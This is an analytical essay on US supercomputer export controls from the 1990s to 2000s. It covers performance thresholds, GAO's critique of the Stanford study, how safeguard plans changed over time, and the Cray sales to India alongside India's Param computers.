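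The upper bound was based on interviews with users and a Defense Department database of some 700 applications. A group of research and development uses started at about 7,000 MTOPS. A group of military operations, including detailed weather forecasting, battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles, started at about 10,000 MTOPS.

The 1996 limits closely match these figures. Commerce justified 7,000 MTOPS as the level that would be widely available within two years, and stated that computers at or above 10,000 MTOPS had a significant number of strategic uses. Goodman and colleagues forecast, however, that the lower bound would overtake the first group of applications by 1997 and the second by 2000. They expected the controls to weaken significantly, and conjectured that by the end of the decade most national security applications would run on computers whose export nobody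 could control. They recommended a fresh review at least every twelve months.

### GAO's objections and the replies

In 1998 GAO found that this study was a key element in the decision to loosen the controls but did not adequately support it. The study offered no empirical evidence that computers below 7,000 MTOPS could not be controlled. Its criteria were vague. For instance, the number of machines at which tracking became difficult could be anywhere from 200 to several thousand. The study also asserted that preventing leakage had become too expensive but did not estimate the cost.

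Commerce and Defense had also asked for the study to assess what countries of concern could do with faster computers. The study covered only American military uses. Its principal author said this was because the government did not systematically collect such data on other countries. A former official told GAO that the Defense Department had not made the assessment itself because nobody had assigned it the task. Scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories had already gathered information on how such countries could use the machines to design nuclear weapons, but Commerce said this information played no part in the decision.

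GAO also asked why the limit for military buyers in tier 3 was 2,000 MTOPS when the study had found that computers below 4,000 or 5,000 MTOPS could not be controlled. Officials could not explain or document the choice of a stricter limit than the study supported. The civilian limit of 7,000 MTOPS relied on the study's forecast for the next two years.

GAO assessed supply using the Export Administration Act's test of whether a country could get comparable computers from outside the United States, without restriction and in sufficient quantity. It found few foreign sellers. Of the three Japanese companies that competed worldwide, two reported no sales to tier 3 countries, and the third did not break its sales down by country. One German company had made several sales to those countries, and a British company had never sold outside the European Union. Japan and Germany controlled exports of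 computers above 2,000 MTOPS to specified destinations. The tier 3 countries had built few machines of their own, and most were slow. American officials put China's at about 2,500 MTOPS and India's at about 2,000, and one believed that Russia had never built a computer faster than that. China had announced a machine of 13,000 MTOPS, but the officials could not confirm this.

Commerce replied that GAO was using an outdated "Cold War concept" and that worldwide availability mattered more. By this it meant the large stock of computers already installed around the world, which it put in the tens of thousands or even millions. Commerce gave four reasons for the 1995 decision: rapid technical change, wide availability, limited controllability and the limited number of national security uses. GAO pointed out that Commerce had itself endorsed the foreign availability test in a report to Congress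 that March. GAO also asked for evidence of the millions of machines and received none.

The Defense Department answered that it had "considered" the risks of sales to countries of concern in 1995, and that the Stanford study was only one of many sources. GAO reviewed the four sources the agencies named and found that officials had consistently cited only the Stanford study in support of the change. Defense produced no new documents showing how it had considered the risks. GAO's inquiry was incomplete because the National Security Council refused it access to the analyses used in the final decision.

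GAO had the stronger argument about the threat assessment, since nobody could produce one. Its evidence on supply is less conclusive. The test in the act counted foreign sellers, but a buyer in a tier 3 country might also get an American machine second-hand from Europe. German officials told GAO that exporters were responsible for complying with American re-export rules, and other foreign officials said they did not enforce those rules on computers sold without a licence. About 72% of the machines exported after the 1996 change went to tier 1 countries, and GAO could not establish whether any were later re-exported improperly. Commerce's argument about the installed base was therefore plausible, but the department had no figures to support it.

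GAO recommended a proper threat assessment and a study of two safeguards against upgrades. The first was to review each computer at the highest performance it could reach, and the second was to physically modify machines for tier 3 countries so that buyers could not expand them. The Stanford researchers had also proposed the first safeguard in their follow-up paper of April 1998.

### The increases of 1999 to 2002

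The limits rose again before anyone had settled these questions. In July 1999 the administration committed to reviewing them every six months. The civilian limit for tier 3 had stayed at 7,000 MTOPS since 1996, but it then rose five times in under three years, to 27 times that level.

Commerce justified the increases mainly by pointing to the computers buyers could already get. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) said computers of up to 6,500 MTOPS were too widely sold to control, and set 6,500 MTOPS as the new limit for military buyers. In March 2000 the Bureau cited continuing technical progress when it raised the limits again.

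That October it abolished the distinction between civilian and military buyers. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) explained that the two limits had reflected a difference between computers with four processors and those with eight, which had been harder to obtain and assemble. Officials no longer saw a difference once better processors, boards and operating systems were on sale around the world. When the limit reached 85,000 MTOPS in January 2001, the Bureau's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) cited the clustering of personal computers as a further reason.

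The standing permission never covered buyers working on missiles or on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. From August 1999, the civilian institute in the example could have bought its 9,000-MTOPS machine without a licence, but the weapons laboratory could not. Exporters still had to work out which kind of buyer they were dealing with, now for much faster computers.

Commerce published the increase to 190,000 MTOPS in the Federal Register on 8 March 2002, but overlooked the paragraph that set the licence requirement, which still read 85,000. The Bureau of Export Administration (2002) corrected it on 25 March. A companion rule, also published on 8 March, raised the level on the multilateral control list from 6,500 to only 28,000 MTOPS, following a December 2000 decision by the Wassenaar members. In December 2003 the United States adopted the members' next increase, to 190,000. From then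 on, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003), computers up to that speed needed no licence except for embargoed and sanctioned countries.

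## What a safeguard plan required

After the agencies reviewed a licence application, the Commerce Department told the exporter which safeguards it wanted, and the buyer accepted them by signing a safeguard plan. A bank might accept a handful of conditions, while a university in a country that officials distrusted could face more than thirty and have the manufacturer's engineers in its computer room.

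### Early and late versions

The early plan, the Supercomputer Safeguard Plan, was part of the export regulations, at 15 CFR 776.11(f)(4). Goodman and colleagues described it in a paper for a December 1992 meeting, when it covered computers of 195 MTOPS and above. Commerce set out similar conditions at length in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (1995). The proposal matches the earlier description on almost every point, from the password rules to the daily inspection of logs. The wording had therefore probably changed little, though some of it may have changed because Commerce had announced in its February 1994 rule that it intended to revise the safeguards for certain countries.

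In January 1996 the Bureau of Export Administration adopted the strictest conditions from that proposal almost word for word and added two more. The resulting list of 36 possible safeguards was still in force in 2001, in *Part 742* of the Export Administration Regulations. By then the bureau also linked to a sample of a standard plan for exporters from its web page *High Performance Computer Export Controls*. The best surviving text of that plan is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*, a government page archived in November 2008.

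| Date | Text | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| By December 1992 | 15 CFR 776.11(f)(4) | Plan for machines of 195 MTOPS and above |
| May 1995 | Proposed Supplement No. 4 to Part 742 | Three sets of conditions, the strictest with 34 possible safeguards |
| January 1996 | 15 CFR 776.10(h) | One list of 36 possible safeguards |
| 2001 | Supplement No. 3 to Part 742 | The same 36 |
| April 2006 | Amendment to the regulations | Removes the list but keeps the requirement for a plan |
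| November 2008 | Archived web page | Standard plan in 15 numbered paragraphs |

The 2008 page is evidently an older text that officials edited. It limits upgrades in weighted teraflops, a unit that the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) introduced. It still refers exporters to a supplement that the government removed on the day it introduced that unit. Its list of barred nationalities also has a stray comma between Iran and Libya, where older lists had Iraq. The requirement to submit a plan outlasted all these texts and was still in the Export Administration Regulations in August 2026.

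### How conditions varied with the buyer and the machine

Under the 1995 proposal, the conditions depended on the destination. A licence for Australia or nine Western European countries had three conditions: secure shipment, no resale or transfer without permission, and no access for certain nationalities. Buyers in nine other countries, including Sweden, Singapore and South Korea, had to accept a "Level 1" plan with nine fixed safeguards, including passwords and monitoring of use. For Poland, Taiwan, Egypt, India and others, officials could choose from the 34 "Level 2" safeguards. They would generally refuse applications for countries targeted by national security controls, but if they approved one, they would choose from the same 34 safeguards.

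From 1996, Commerce could choose any of the 36 safeguards for any licensed sale, depending on the country, the buyer and the purpose. Under the 1995 proposal, officials generally wanted fewer safeguards for a computer with a single purpose, such as oil exploration, than for one with many, such as a university's. Banks, insurers, operators of reservation systems and a few other commercial users usually qualified for a reduced set if they used the machine only for that business.

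By 2004, about 90% of licences for tier 3 countries carried the standard plan, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Officials examined military buyers, research institutions and universities more closely, especially if people elsewhere would have full use of the machine, and could place extra conditions on these buyers.

### Who signed the plan and who enforced it

The buyer always signed the plan, and under the 1996 list the export control authorities of the buyer's country also had to certify it. Their certificate stated that the buyer had declared what it would use the computer for and had promised to follow the safeguards. The foreign government also agreed to tell the United States of any sign of trouble, such as a change of ownership, but it did not guarantee that the buyer would keep its word.

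By 2004 officials mostly asked for a certificate from the buyer's government when the buyer was a military body or university in a tier 3 country, or when the computer was particularly fast. The buyer took the signed plan to its government, which certified it and gave it to the American embassy. The exporter could find the right agency and brief its officials but was not allowed to handle the document, which made it harder for a seller to forge a certificate.

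The buyer's security staff enforced the plan from day to day. Under the 1996 list, the buyer stationed them at the machine, and either the buyer or its government selected them. The exporter's representatives guided these guards and had to be present when the guards opened accounts, assigned passwords or approved programs. Commerce could also require the exporter to supply staff to manage and operate the site for a set period, and the exporter's staff did work on site in India.

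The 1996 list included two further checks on the guards. The first was a quarterly audit by an independent consultant, whom both governments approved and the buyer paid. The 1995 proposal defined an independent consultant as a private firm in the buyer's country that neither the buyer nor the government owned or controlled. The second was a technical committee, with at least one member from the exporter, that approved every account.

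The standard plan of 2008 had neither of these. It gave the daily tasks to "security personnel" without naming their employer, but they were presumably the buyer's staff, since only the buyer made the promises. The exporter's main remaining roles were to receive reports of security breaches and take part in inspections. Anyone judging such a plan should therefore ask whether the people who check the logs could lose their jobs for reporting what they find.

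### Uses, transfers and upgrades

Each version of the detailed plan limited the machine to the activities that Commerce had approved. The standard plan also names forbidden uses:

- nuclear explosives
- rockets and drones intended to deliver weapons of mass destruction
- facilities for producing chemical or biological weapons
- nuclear fuel and heavy water plants in countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty
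- national security work that the exporting country's government had not authorised.

The approved uses restricted the buyer more than the prohibitions did. A weather service that rented time to a carmaker for crash simulations would break the plan, even though the work had nothing to do with weapons. Drafters therefore gain more from describing the approved work narrowly than from adding prohibitions. Two conditions on the 1996 list helped keep buyers to the approved uses. The exporter could ship only software that served those uses, and the licence could cap monthly processor time.

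The 1995 proposal went further in one respect, barring buyers under a safeguard plan from the prohibited activities altogether, even on other computers. The standard plan forbids only using the licensed machine for them. An institute that designed missiles on one computer and studied the climate on another could sign the standard plan truthfully, although officials might still have refused it a licence.

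The buyer also needed written permission to re-export the computer or transfer it within the country. Under the 1996 list, the exporter was responsible for preventing theft during delivery and could not use the services or facilities of a tier 4 country to ship the computer.

The standard plan requires permission for any change that would raise the computer's rated performance, including combining equipment. This covers a buyer who moves boards from one machine to another, which rules for exporters could not cover. The 1996 list contains no such requirement. Under it, the exporter instead did all maintenance and kept a minimal stock of spare parts where only its own representatives could get at them.

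The later upgrade clause also had a gap. A rating in weighted teraflops doesn't count standard networks, so a buyer could have used one to connect the licensed machine to many other computers without breaking the clause. The limits on use and access would still have applied.

### The building, the passwords and the barred nationalities

The 1996 list required the buyer to keep the whole system in one secure building and to admit only the few people needed to run it. The standard plan requires "a secure facility", protected against theft and unauthorised entry at all times. Both require round-the-clock supervision or monitoring of computer security, but neither explicitly requires a guard beside the machine.

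Approved users logged in with passwords, which security staff changed often and at unpredictable intervals. The staff decided which users were acceptable and could refuse anyone a password. A user who misused a password lost access. Under the 1996 list, only the exporter's representatives could change the password system or see the operating system's source code. Without such a rule, the buyer's engineers might be able to bypass the accounts that security staff were checking.

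The number of barred nationalities fell over time. The 1995 proposal excluded people from every country to which officials generally refused supercomputers, unless they were permanent residents of the United States, Japan or one of ten other allied countries. It also excluded people from Level 2 countries who took part in weapons activities. The 1996 list named only nationals of the seven tier 4 countries, and by 2008 there were six: Cuba, Iran, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria.

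A barred national can easily evade a nationality rule by having a colleague run the job. The 1996 list therefore also forbade work on behalf of barred nationals and direct links to networks they operated. The standard plan omits both clauses, so a guard could have stopped a job run for a barred national only if it fell outside the approved uses.

### Computational access and remote users

Officials had to define use to control who used a supercomputer. The 1995 proposal defined computational access as any processing of data on the machine, including retrieving a file. The standard plan defines it as "the ability to create, load, or execute a program", and includes the powers of a system administrator. It excludes retrieving stored data and exchanging transactional data with an approved program, as a bank does.

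Under the later definition, a clerk who enters a payment does not have computational access. An administrator does, even one who never runs a calculation, because administrators can install programs for others. A student who downloads last night's weather forecast would have computational access under the 1995 wording but not under the standard plan.

Scientific programs are harder to classify than banking ones. A program that simulates fluid flow may read its entire problem from an input file, including the shapes, materials and starting pressures. Suppose a remote user sends only that file and an operator at the site starts the run. The user has not loaded or executed a program, but has chosen what the computer will calculate. The exemption is for "transactional data", so a careful official would probably refuse to apply it here. A drafter can avoid this dispute by stating which inputs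 a remote user may change.

The early plan kept out nearly all remote users. Goodman and colleagues describe a "complete lack of connection to networks or remote terminals". The 1995 and 1996 texts generally banned such connections, but Commerce could authorise exceptions. An authorised terminal needed a dedicated line and the same physical security as the computer centre, and it received very little computing power. Security staff checked the user's password and identity before each connection, and data from outside passed through a separate processor so that someone could examine it first.

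The standard plan banned only remote computational access, unless Commerce allowed it. If Commerce allowed it, the buyer had to protect the system and keep an audit trail of all users. The 2004 guidance distinguished between remote users who could run anything and those limited to a particular application. For the first group, a responsible person at each remote site might have to sign an addendum to the plan. For employees of a large corporation who ran only specific business software, one signature from the parent company or its system administrator was enough.

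### Inspecting the programs

The most demanding part of the 1996 list governed what a user had to do before running a large calculation. It divided all work into development and production:

1. Security staff verified that the user's project matched an approved use.
2. The user wrote and tested the program in development mode, where staff could inspect it and limit its share of the machine.
3. Security staff and the exporter's representatives certified the finished program.
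4. The user ran it in production mode, with the machine's full resources but no ability to change the program.
5. Any later modification needed fresh approval.

Staff could also stop a calculation in progress and examine its output. At a university or similar site, a review group of experts from each department assessed every request, set the amount of computing each project should need, and reported monthly on runs that exceeded it.

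The standard plan drops the two modes and the certification. Security staff inspect programs "as necessary" and must remove any that do not conform to the licence. A user could therefore finish a forbidden calculation before anyone looked at the program, which was much harder to do under the 1996 procedure.

### Logs, reports and visits

Under the 1996 list, usage logs recorded at least the users, dates, times and amount of system time used. Separate authorisation logs recorded the users, project names and stated purposes. The operating system also recorded how each production job behaved, so staff could build a statistical profile of the program.

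Security staff had to inspect the logs daily and keep them for at least a year. They also wrote a monthly report with the exporter's representatives. The Bureau of Export Administration estimated that the paperwork took five minutes for each log and thirty for each monthly report. In that time, staff could notice an unfamiliar name or an unusually long run, but they could not study a scientific program.

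Under the standard plan, staff inspect the logs "to the extent necessary" and keep them for two years. The longer retention period lets a visiting inspector look further back, but without the daily check, a breach that staff would have caught the next morning in 1996 might go unnoticed until an official asked for the records.

Both versions require the buyer to admit inspectors at short notice, but neither specifies the notice period. The 1996 list calls for at least one visit a year and lets inspectors read source code, machine code, and input and output data, including samples staff had stored earlier. The standard plan sets no minimum number of visits. Inspectors may analyse any program run on the machine, check current and archived logs, and verify that every user is acceptable. The 1996 list also allows the United States to require a remote connection through which the exporter can inspect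 work in progress.

Under the 1996 list, the buyer reported problems to the exporter and to the buyer's own government, and the exporter reported them to Commerce. Commerce could then suspend the licence or withhold spare parts, which gave it some leverage after the computer left the country. Under the standard plan, the buyer reported breaches to the exporter's representatives, and the only penalty in the text was the loss of a user's password.

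### Hard and soft controls

Goodman and colleagues, who included both American and Russian specialists, divided safeguards into hard controls, which prevent misuse or make it difficult, and soft controls, which detect it. They counted the restrictions on entry, passwords, programs and networks as hard, and the logs, the records of each program's behaviour and the detection of break-in attempts as soft. The table applies their distinction to the main clauses. Some clauses are only promises and need a hard or soft control to back them up.

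| Safeguard | Type | 1996 list | Standard plan, 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved uses only | Promise | Yes | Yes |
| No transfer or re-export | Promise | Yes | Yes |
| Upgrades | Hard in 1996, promise in 2008 | Exporter controls spare parts | Buyer needs permission |
| Secure building | Hard | Yes | Yes |
| Passwords | Hard | Exporter's representatives supervise | Security staff alone |
| Outside connections | Hard | No networks or remote terminals without permission | No remote computational access without permission |
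| Approval of programs | Hard | Before full-scale use | No prior approval |
| Removal of programs | Hard, after detection | Staff can suspend a run | Staff must remove the program |
| Usage logs | Soft | Daily inspection, kept one year | Inspection as needed, kept two years |
| Independent audit | Soft | Quarterly | None |
| Government inspection | Soft | At least yearly, at short notice | At short notice |

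Most of the safeguards that disappeared were hard controls, and nearly all of them had depended on the exporter's presence. The comparison somewhat overstates the change, because officials chose conditions from the 1996 list, while most tier 3 buyers received the whole standard plan, to which officials could add.

Goodman and colleagues also suggested that a seller could limit a machine by supplying too little storage or leaving out advanced software, then lift the limits as trust grew. They built this idea into staged proposals for Russia. They wanted soft controls to outlast hard ones, so that governments could still verify what a buyer was doing after lifting the restrictions.

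### What the logs could not show

That plan depended on logs. A log can show which programs each person uses, for how long, and how each program uses the machine's resources. Goodman and colleagues acknowledged that this gives a general idea of what is happening but is not enough to identify the problem a program is solving.

A fluid dynamics program, for example, divides space into small cells and stores a few numbers for each, typically the density, the energy and the velocity in three directions. It then calculates how these change over many short time steps. Weather forecasters apply this method to air, and weapon designers can apply it to metal, because explosives compress the metal so violently that it flows. Goodman and colleagues listed both fluid modelling and weather prediction among civilian uses with indirect military relevance.

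The processor time for such a calculation is roughly:

time = cells × time steps × operations per cell per step ÷ operations per second

A hypothetical calculation divides a cube into 200 cells along each side, or 8 million in all. It runs for 10,000 steps, with 1,000 operations per cell at each step. On a computer that sustains one billion operations per second, this takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours. Storing five eight-byte numbers for each cell takes 320 megabytes of memory. Both figures are the same whether the cells contain air or metal.

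| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| User | Approved researcher | Same researcher |
| Program | Approved flow program | Same program |
| Processor time | 22 hours | 22 hours |
| Memory | 320 megabytes | 320 megabytes |
| Problem, absent from the log | Air crossing a mountain range | Metal under explosive compression |

The example assumes a general-purpose program that reads the material and the starting conditions from a file. Real forecasting and weapons programs differ from each other more than the example suggests. A forecast must represent clouds and sunlight, while a weapons calculation must represent metals at extreme pressure and eventually nuclear reactions. The extra physics changes the number of operations per cell, so a statistical profile might show that a program was doing unfamiliar work, but it would not show what the work was.

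Logs were therefore most useful where the approved work was narrow and regular. A weather centre runs the same forecast at the same hours every day, so an unexplained 22-hour job would stand out. At a university, where dozens of researchers run changing programs, the same job would look ordinary. This helps explain why officials wanted more safeguards for computers used for many purposes.

Somebody had to look at the input, the output or the program to find out what the second run was for. The 1996 list provided for all of these, through random sampling of data, inspection of output and review by experts. But whoever did the checking had to be able to recognise a weapons problem. The exporter's engineers knew the computer but not necessarily how a warhead works, and the university reviewers were the user's colleagues. Even an expert might have trouble, because physicists often rescale such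 problems into numbers without units, which can hide how dense or hot the material is.

Tighter physical control would not have solved the difficulty of telling applications apart as they ran. Goodman and colleagues noted that this had also been a problem for proposals to give foreign scientists remote access to a computer under American physical control. An American operator could lock the door and cut off any user but still not know which problem the program was solving.

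## The Cray computers sold and refused to India

Between 1985 and 1992 India tried to buy Cray computers for a weather centre in New Delhi and a research institute in Bangalore, but only the weather centre got one. Both negotiations stalled over whether Americans would be present in the computer room.

Indian officials first requested the XMP-24, a Cray with two processors, to forecast monsoons. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*, published in December 1986, a supercomputer could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours, while slower machines took more than 150 hours, by which time six of the ten days would have passed. American officials worried that the technology would reach the Soviet Union, India's main arms supplier, or that India would use the machine for weapons.

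### Sovereignty and the 1986 talks

American negotiators wanted their own people to operate the computer and to inspect it without warning. India objected that both demands infringed its sovereignty, and the talks stalled for a year. In December 1986 the negotiators initialled a tentative safeguards agreement in New Delhi. The two governments kept its details secret, but observers widely believed the United States had dropped both demands. Sources close to the talks told Reuters that each side had conceded more than its instructions allowed.

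India had some bargaining power because it was also considering a Japanese machine. In November 1986 the United States and Japan agreed on ground rules for competing over the sale, but the US government soon complained that the Japanese were not following them.

President Reagan accepted the safeguards in a letter that his ambassador handed to Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi on 25 March 1987 (National Security Archive 1987). But he had not agreed to the XMP-24. Within two days, Indian officials complained to Reuters about press reports that Washington was offering a weaker computer.

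In October, days before Gandhi visited Washington, the two governments signed one agreement on the sale of the single-processor XMP-14 and another setting guidelines for future computer exports to India. The Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* put the price at $20 million. Until then, Cray had sold this model only to Western allies and the Arabian-American Oil Company.

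A minister defended the purchase that November in the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of India's parliament. The house's record, *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U.S.A* (1987), gives his answer that the XMP-24 was "not considered releasable", but that the XMP-14 contained the same technology and identical processors. If he was right, withholding the second processor limited India's computing power but did not keep Cray's technology from anyone who might study the machine. The meteorologist Jagadish Shukla later complained that India had paid full price for "a very ordinary computer", according to ThePrint.

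India signed the contract with Cray on 5 May 1988, along with an agreement for system software and hardware maintenance, according to a later answer in the Rajya Sabha (1988). The weather centre (NCMRWF) dedicated the machine on 25 March 1989, about four years after India first asked for one.

The limit to one processor may not have lasted. In October 1987, Gandhi had written to Reagan that he hoped for a quick upgrade, in another letter held by the National Security Archive. Cray's model numbers gave the number of processors followed by the memory in millions of words, so an XMP-14 had one processor and four million words. Dhekne (2005), describing the Indian computers that later replaced the centre's Cray, calls the old machine an XMP216, which implies two processors and four times the original memory. If the name is correct, India ended up with a larger machine than the one it had originally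 been refused.

### Safeguards at the weather centre

Indian staff operated the computer. The fullest description of the arrangement is in *Designing the Third World Bomb* (Wisconsin Academy Review, 1990) by Gary Milhollin of the Wisconsin Project, who opposed further sales. He called the computer a "single-user, single-use" machine. The Indian weather bureau ran one program on it and fed it one kind of data, so an audit could readily detect anything else. Milhollin had no reason to overstate the safeguards, which makes his concession more credible. He did not say whether anyone had carried out such an audit.

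There is less evidence about who guarded the machine. Martin and Raghuram (1996) wrote in *Fray over Cray*, an article in the Indian magazine Down To Earth, that it had been under "direct" US security until 1994. They did not explain whether this meant American officials, Cray's employees or Indian guards who answered to them. A trade newsletter's report, posted online by Halan (1993) in *Unable to Buy a Cray, India Builds Its Own Supercomputers*, suggests that it meant Cray's employees. According to the report, the United States proposed placing Cray representatives "also" at the Bangalore institute, which implies that they were already in New Delhi.

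This may be consistent with the reports that Washington had dropped its demand to operate the machine. Cray's engineers could have monitored the computer while Indians ran it, and the maintenance agreement gave them an ordinary commercial reason to be on site. India may have found their presence easier to accept than that of American officials with a right to make surprise inspections.

The end date of 1994 also needs some caution, because the same magazine misdated the purchase of the Cray that year. Down To Earth's *Superdoopercomputer at cutprice* (June 1994) put it about 15 years earlier, when the contract was only six years old. But 1994 does fit a change in the American rules. That February the Commerce Department raised the supercomputer threshold to 1,500 MTOPS and released buyers from conditions on machines that no longer needed an individual licence. NCAR's *CRI Cray X-MP* gives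 a peak of 941 megaflops for the four-processor model owned by the American atmospheric research centre, or about 235 per processor. Even with two processors, the New Delhi machine would have been far below the new threshold. The guards may have left because the rules had changed, whatever Washington then thought of India's conduct.

None of these accounts describes the logs. The governments kept the terms of the agreement with India secret, so it is unknown whether they included the standard clauses on logging.

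### The engineers who were turned away

The only public sign that the safeguards worked was a complaint about them. In May 1992 the Times of India reported that aeronautical engineers had tried to use the weather service's Cray for "urgent calculations" on a light combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. They were turned away, and the press blamed "American highhandedness". Cray officials cited the episode as proof that the safeguards prevented diversion, according to the Washington Post report *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach, 1993).

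The story is believable, since an Indian newspaper had little to gain by inventing a success for American controls, and it supports the claim that Americans had a say over access. But Cray had a reason to praise the safeguards when it drew attention to the story, because it had just lost a second Indian sale in a dispute over them. A single refusal is also weak evidence about the system as a whole. The engineers asked openly, so the episode shows only that the centre refused outsiders with an obviously military job. Only someone who examined the logs and the programs could have determined whether a forecaster with a valid password could have run the same calculation for a friend.

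Indian defence officials also knew by then that they could not use the machine. In an article published by DRDO, India's defence research organisation, a scientist recalls a conversation in March 1987 with V. S. Arunachalam, the defence minister's scientific adviser. Arunachalam told him that the combat aircraft programme needed a supercomputer but could not use the Cray, and that the only alternative was to build one. The programme had planned for five years without the Cray, so it had little need to break into it.

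The United States was itself helping with the aircraft. In the letter approving the supercomputer, Reagan told Gandhi that the Defense Department had finished reviewing which technologies it could release for the project. Whoever refused the engineers was therefore enforcing the rule that the machine was for weather, without weighing the harm the particular calculation might do, and a guard can enforce such a rule without understanding aerodynamics.

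### The Cray that never left Wisconsin

In about 1990 Cray built another X-MP, number 1205, for the Indian Institute of Science, a research university in Bangalore. The machine cost $10 million, and the institute's faculty would have used it for many kinds of work.

Officials in Washington disagreed about the sale. In The Washington Post (1990) that April, Milhollin named the State and Commerce departments as its main supporters. The Pentagon had vetoed every such export under Reagan but now favoured them, while the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the Energy Department resisted. By the following winter, Milhollin wrote that the Pentagon was again among the opponents.

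His first argument against the sale was that the institute was studying stresses on rocket bodies, supersonic combustion and the performance of solid rocket fuel. India's first intermediate-range missile, launched in 1989, had used a solid-fuel first stage from the civilian space programme. He then argued that no inspector could separate permitted from forbidden work at such a site, because the equations for airflow around an aircraft are basically the same as those for a missile, and a university runs many programs on many kinds of data. India also failed all five of the Commerce Department's tests for nuclear non-proliferation, which included membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and international inspection of all nuclear activities.

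| | Weather centre, New Delhi | Indian Institute of Science, Bangalore |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Weather bureau staff | Faculty in many fields |
| Programs | One forecasting program | Many, changing with the research |
| Cray representatives on site | Apparently yes | Proposed by Washington, resisted by India |
| Outcome | In service from 1989 | India withdrew in December 1992 |

Cray replied that the sale included enough safeguards, and cited the machine in New Delhi. But access was easier to control there, because a weather bureau could simply turn away a missile engineer, who at the institute might have been a professor with an account. Success in New Delhi was therefore poor evidence that safeguards would work at the institute, and Milhollin had the stronger argument.

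For two years, the Bush administration could not decide which safeguards would be enough. Auerbach's report blames the delay in Washington for the collapse of the deal. According to the newsletter report that Halan posted, the Indian government also balked at having Cray representatives at the institute. This was the same objection as in 1986, and it made India partly responsible for the delay. India pulled out in December 1992. Cray could not find another buyer because the design was 11 years old and customers could get a newer machine for the same money. Its staff stripped off the outer panels and used the computer to test spare parts.

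### Param

By then India had a supercomputer of its own. The government had founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) in November 1987, a month after the XMP-14 agreement. A minister told the lower house of parliament, the Lok Sabha (1988), that C-DAC had three years to build a parallel computer. The first Param went on sale in 1991. It linked transputers, British microprocessors with built-in connections. Its designers depended on importing these chips, which the supercomputer rules did not block. Each processor had its own memory and exchanged data by sending messages. A later model, the Param 8600, had 256 parallel processors and 64 sequential ones.

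Param was one of several such projects. Patnaik, of the Indian Institute of Science, lists four more: Flosolver at the National Aerospace Laboratory, PACE at a defence research group, Anupam at the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre and CHIPPS at a telecommunications centre. The atomic and defence groups could use their machines for work that a safeguard plan would have forbidden.

Cray and its allies thought the United States had done this harm to itself. Lisa Kjaer, Cray's director of international trade affairs, told Auerbach that the US government had "essentially created competition" for American computer makers. India could now buy a cheaper machine without spending hard currency, and its anger at giving up control over how it used a Cray outweighed the appeal of the better product. Willard Workman of the US Chamber of Commerce called the affair a "horror story" for non-proliferation as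 well as for trade. India could use Param in its nuclear programme without restriction and could sell it to Iran, Iraq or Libya.

Milhollin drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts. He argued that if the policy had forced India to develop its own supercomputer, it had worked, because India had to make do with an inferior machine. He compared selling India a better one to selling someone an assault rifle because he can already make a pistol.

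Part of Kjaer's argument does not fit the dates. C-DAC started work more than two years before Cray built the institute's machine, so the delay over that sale cannot have led to Param. The longer struggle over the first Cray is a more plausible cause. Arunachalam's remark is direct evidence that American restrictions led India to build PACE, but PACE was for weapons developers, to whom Cray could not have sold anyway.

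The commercial threat was also smaller than it looked in 1993. Auerbach reported 14 buyers, including universities in Canada, Britain and Germany and two research institutes in Russia. C-DAC's *Success Stories* confirms that a Param 8000 went to an institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences in Moscow in 1991–92. But Martin and Raghuram counted only four foreign sales among the 30 machines C-DAC had sold by October 1996. Auerbach's 1993 list has more foreign buyers than that, so some of them may never have taken delivery.

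### Was Param 28 times as powerful?

Auerbach also reported that the latest Param was 28 times more powerful than the Cray India had agreed to buy. If so, the policy had denied India very little. The 28-fold figure probably compares theoretical peaks. The newsletter report gave the Param 8600 a peak of 6 gigaflops, about 26 times the 235-megaflop peak of one X-MP processor.

A parallel computer reaches its peak only if all its processors are busy at once. Suppose, to simplify, that the 6,000 megaflops came from 256 equal processors. Each would run at about 23 megaflops, a tenth of the speed of the Cray processor. Any part of a program that could not be divided would have to run on one of these slow processors while the others waited. The speed relative to the Cray is then:

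relative speed = 1 ÷ [10 × (s + (1 − s)/256)]

Here s is the share of the work that cannot be divided. If s is zero, Param is about 26 times as fast as the Cray. If s is 1%, it is 7 times as fast, and at 10% the two machines are about equal. The formula overstates Param's speed because it ignores the time processors spend exchanging data. In a weather model they must exchange data constantly, since the air in each region affects the air in neighbouring regions.

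Several groups ran weather programs on the Indian machines:

| Indian machine | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications centre's parallel system, 16 processors | One processor of a Cray XMP-216, ten-day run of a global model | About 8 times slower |
| Flosolver, 4 processors | Weather centre's Cray, forecasting code | Slower |
| Param, about 1994 | Weather centre's Cray, forecasting code | Disputed |
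| Param 10000, late 1990s | Cray XMP, ten-day forecast | About 3 times faster |

*Modification of T21 Global Circulation Model for Implementation on Parallel-Processing System* (Dash, 1993) reports that the Flosolver team expected to match the Cray by doubling the number of processors to eight, at a cost of 5 million rupees, compared with 200 million for the Cray.

Lokesh Bhasin, who had helped to adapt the weather centre's program for Param, told Martin and Raghuram that the results were not exact, the gain from adding processors was poor and the performance was unstable. By then he had left C-DAC for Silicon Graphics-Cray Research, which was trying to sell in India. C-DAC's director, V. P. Bhatkar, replied that the program had been written for a Cray and that Param had met the benchmarks anyway. He showed the reporters a test in which Param greatly reduced the running time. Both men had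 a stake in how Param was judged, but neither described anything like a 28-fold advantage.

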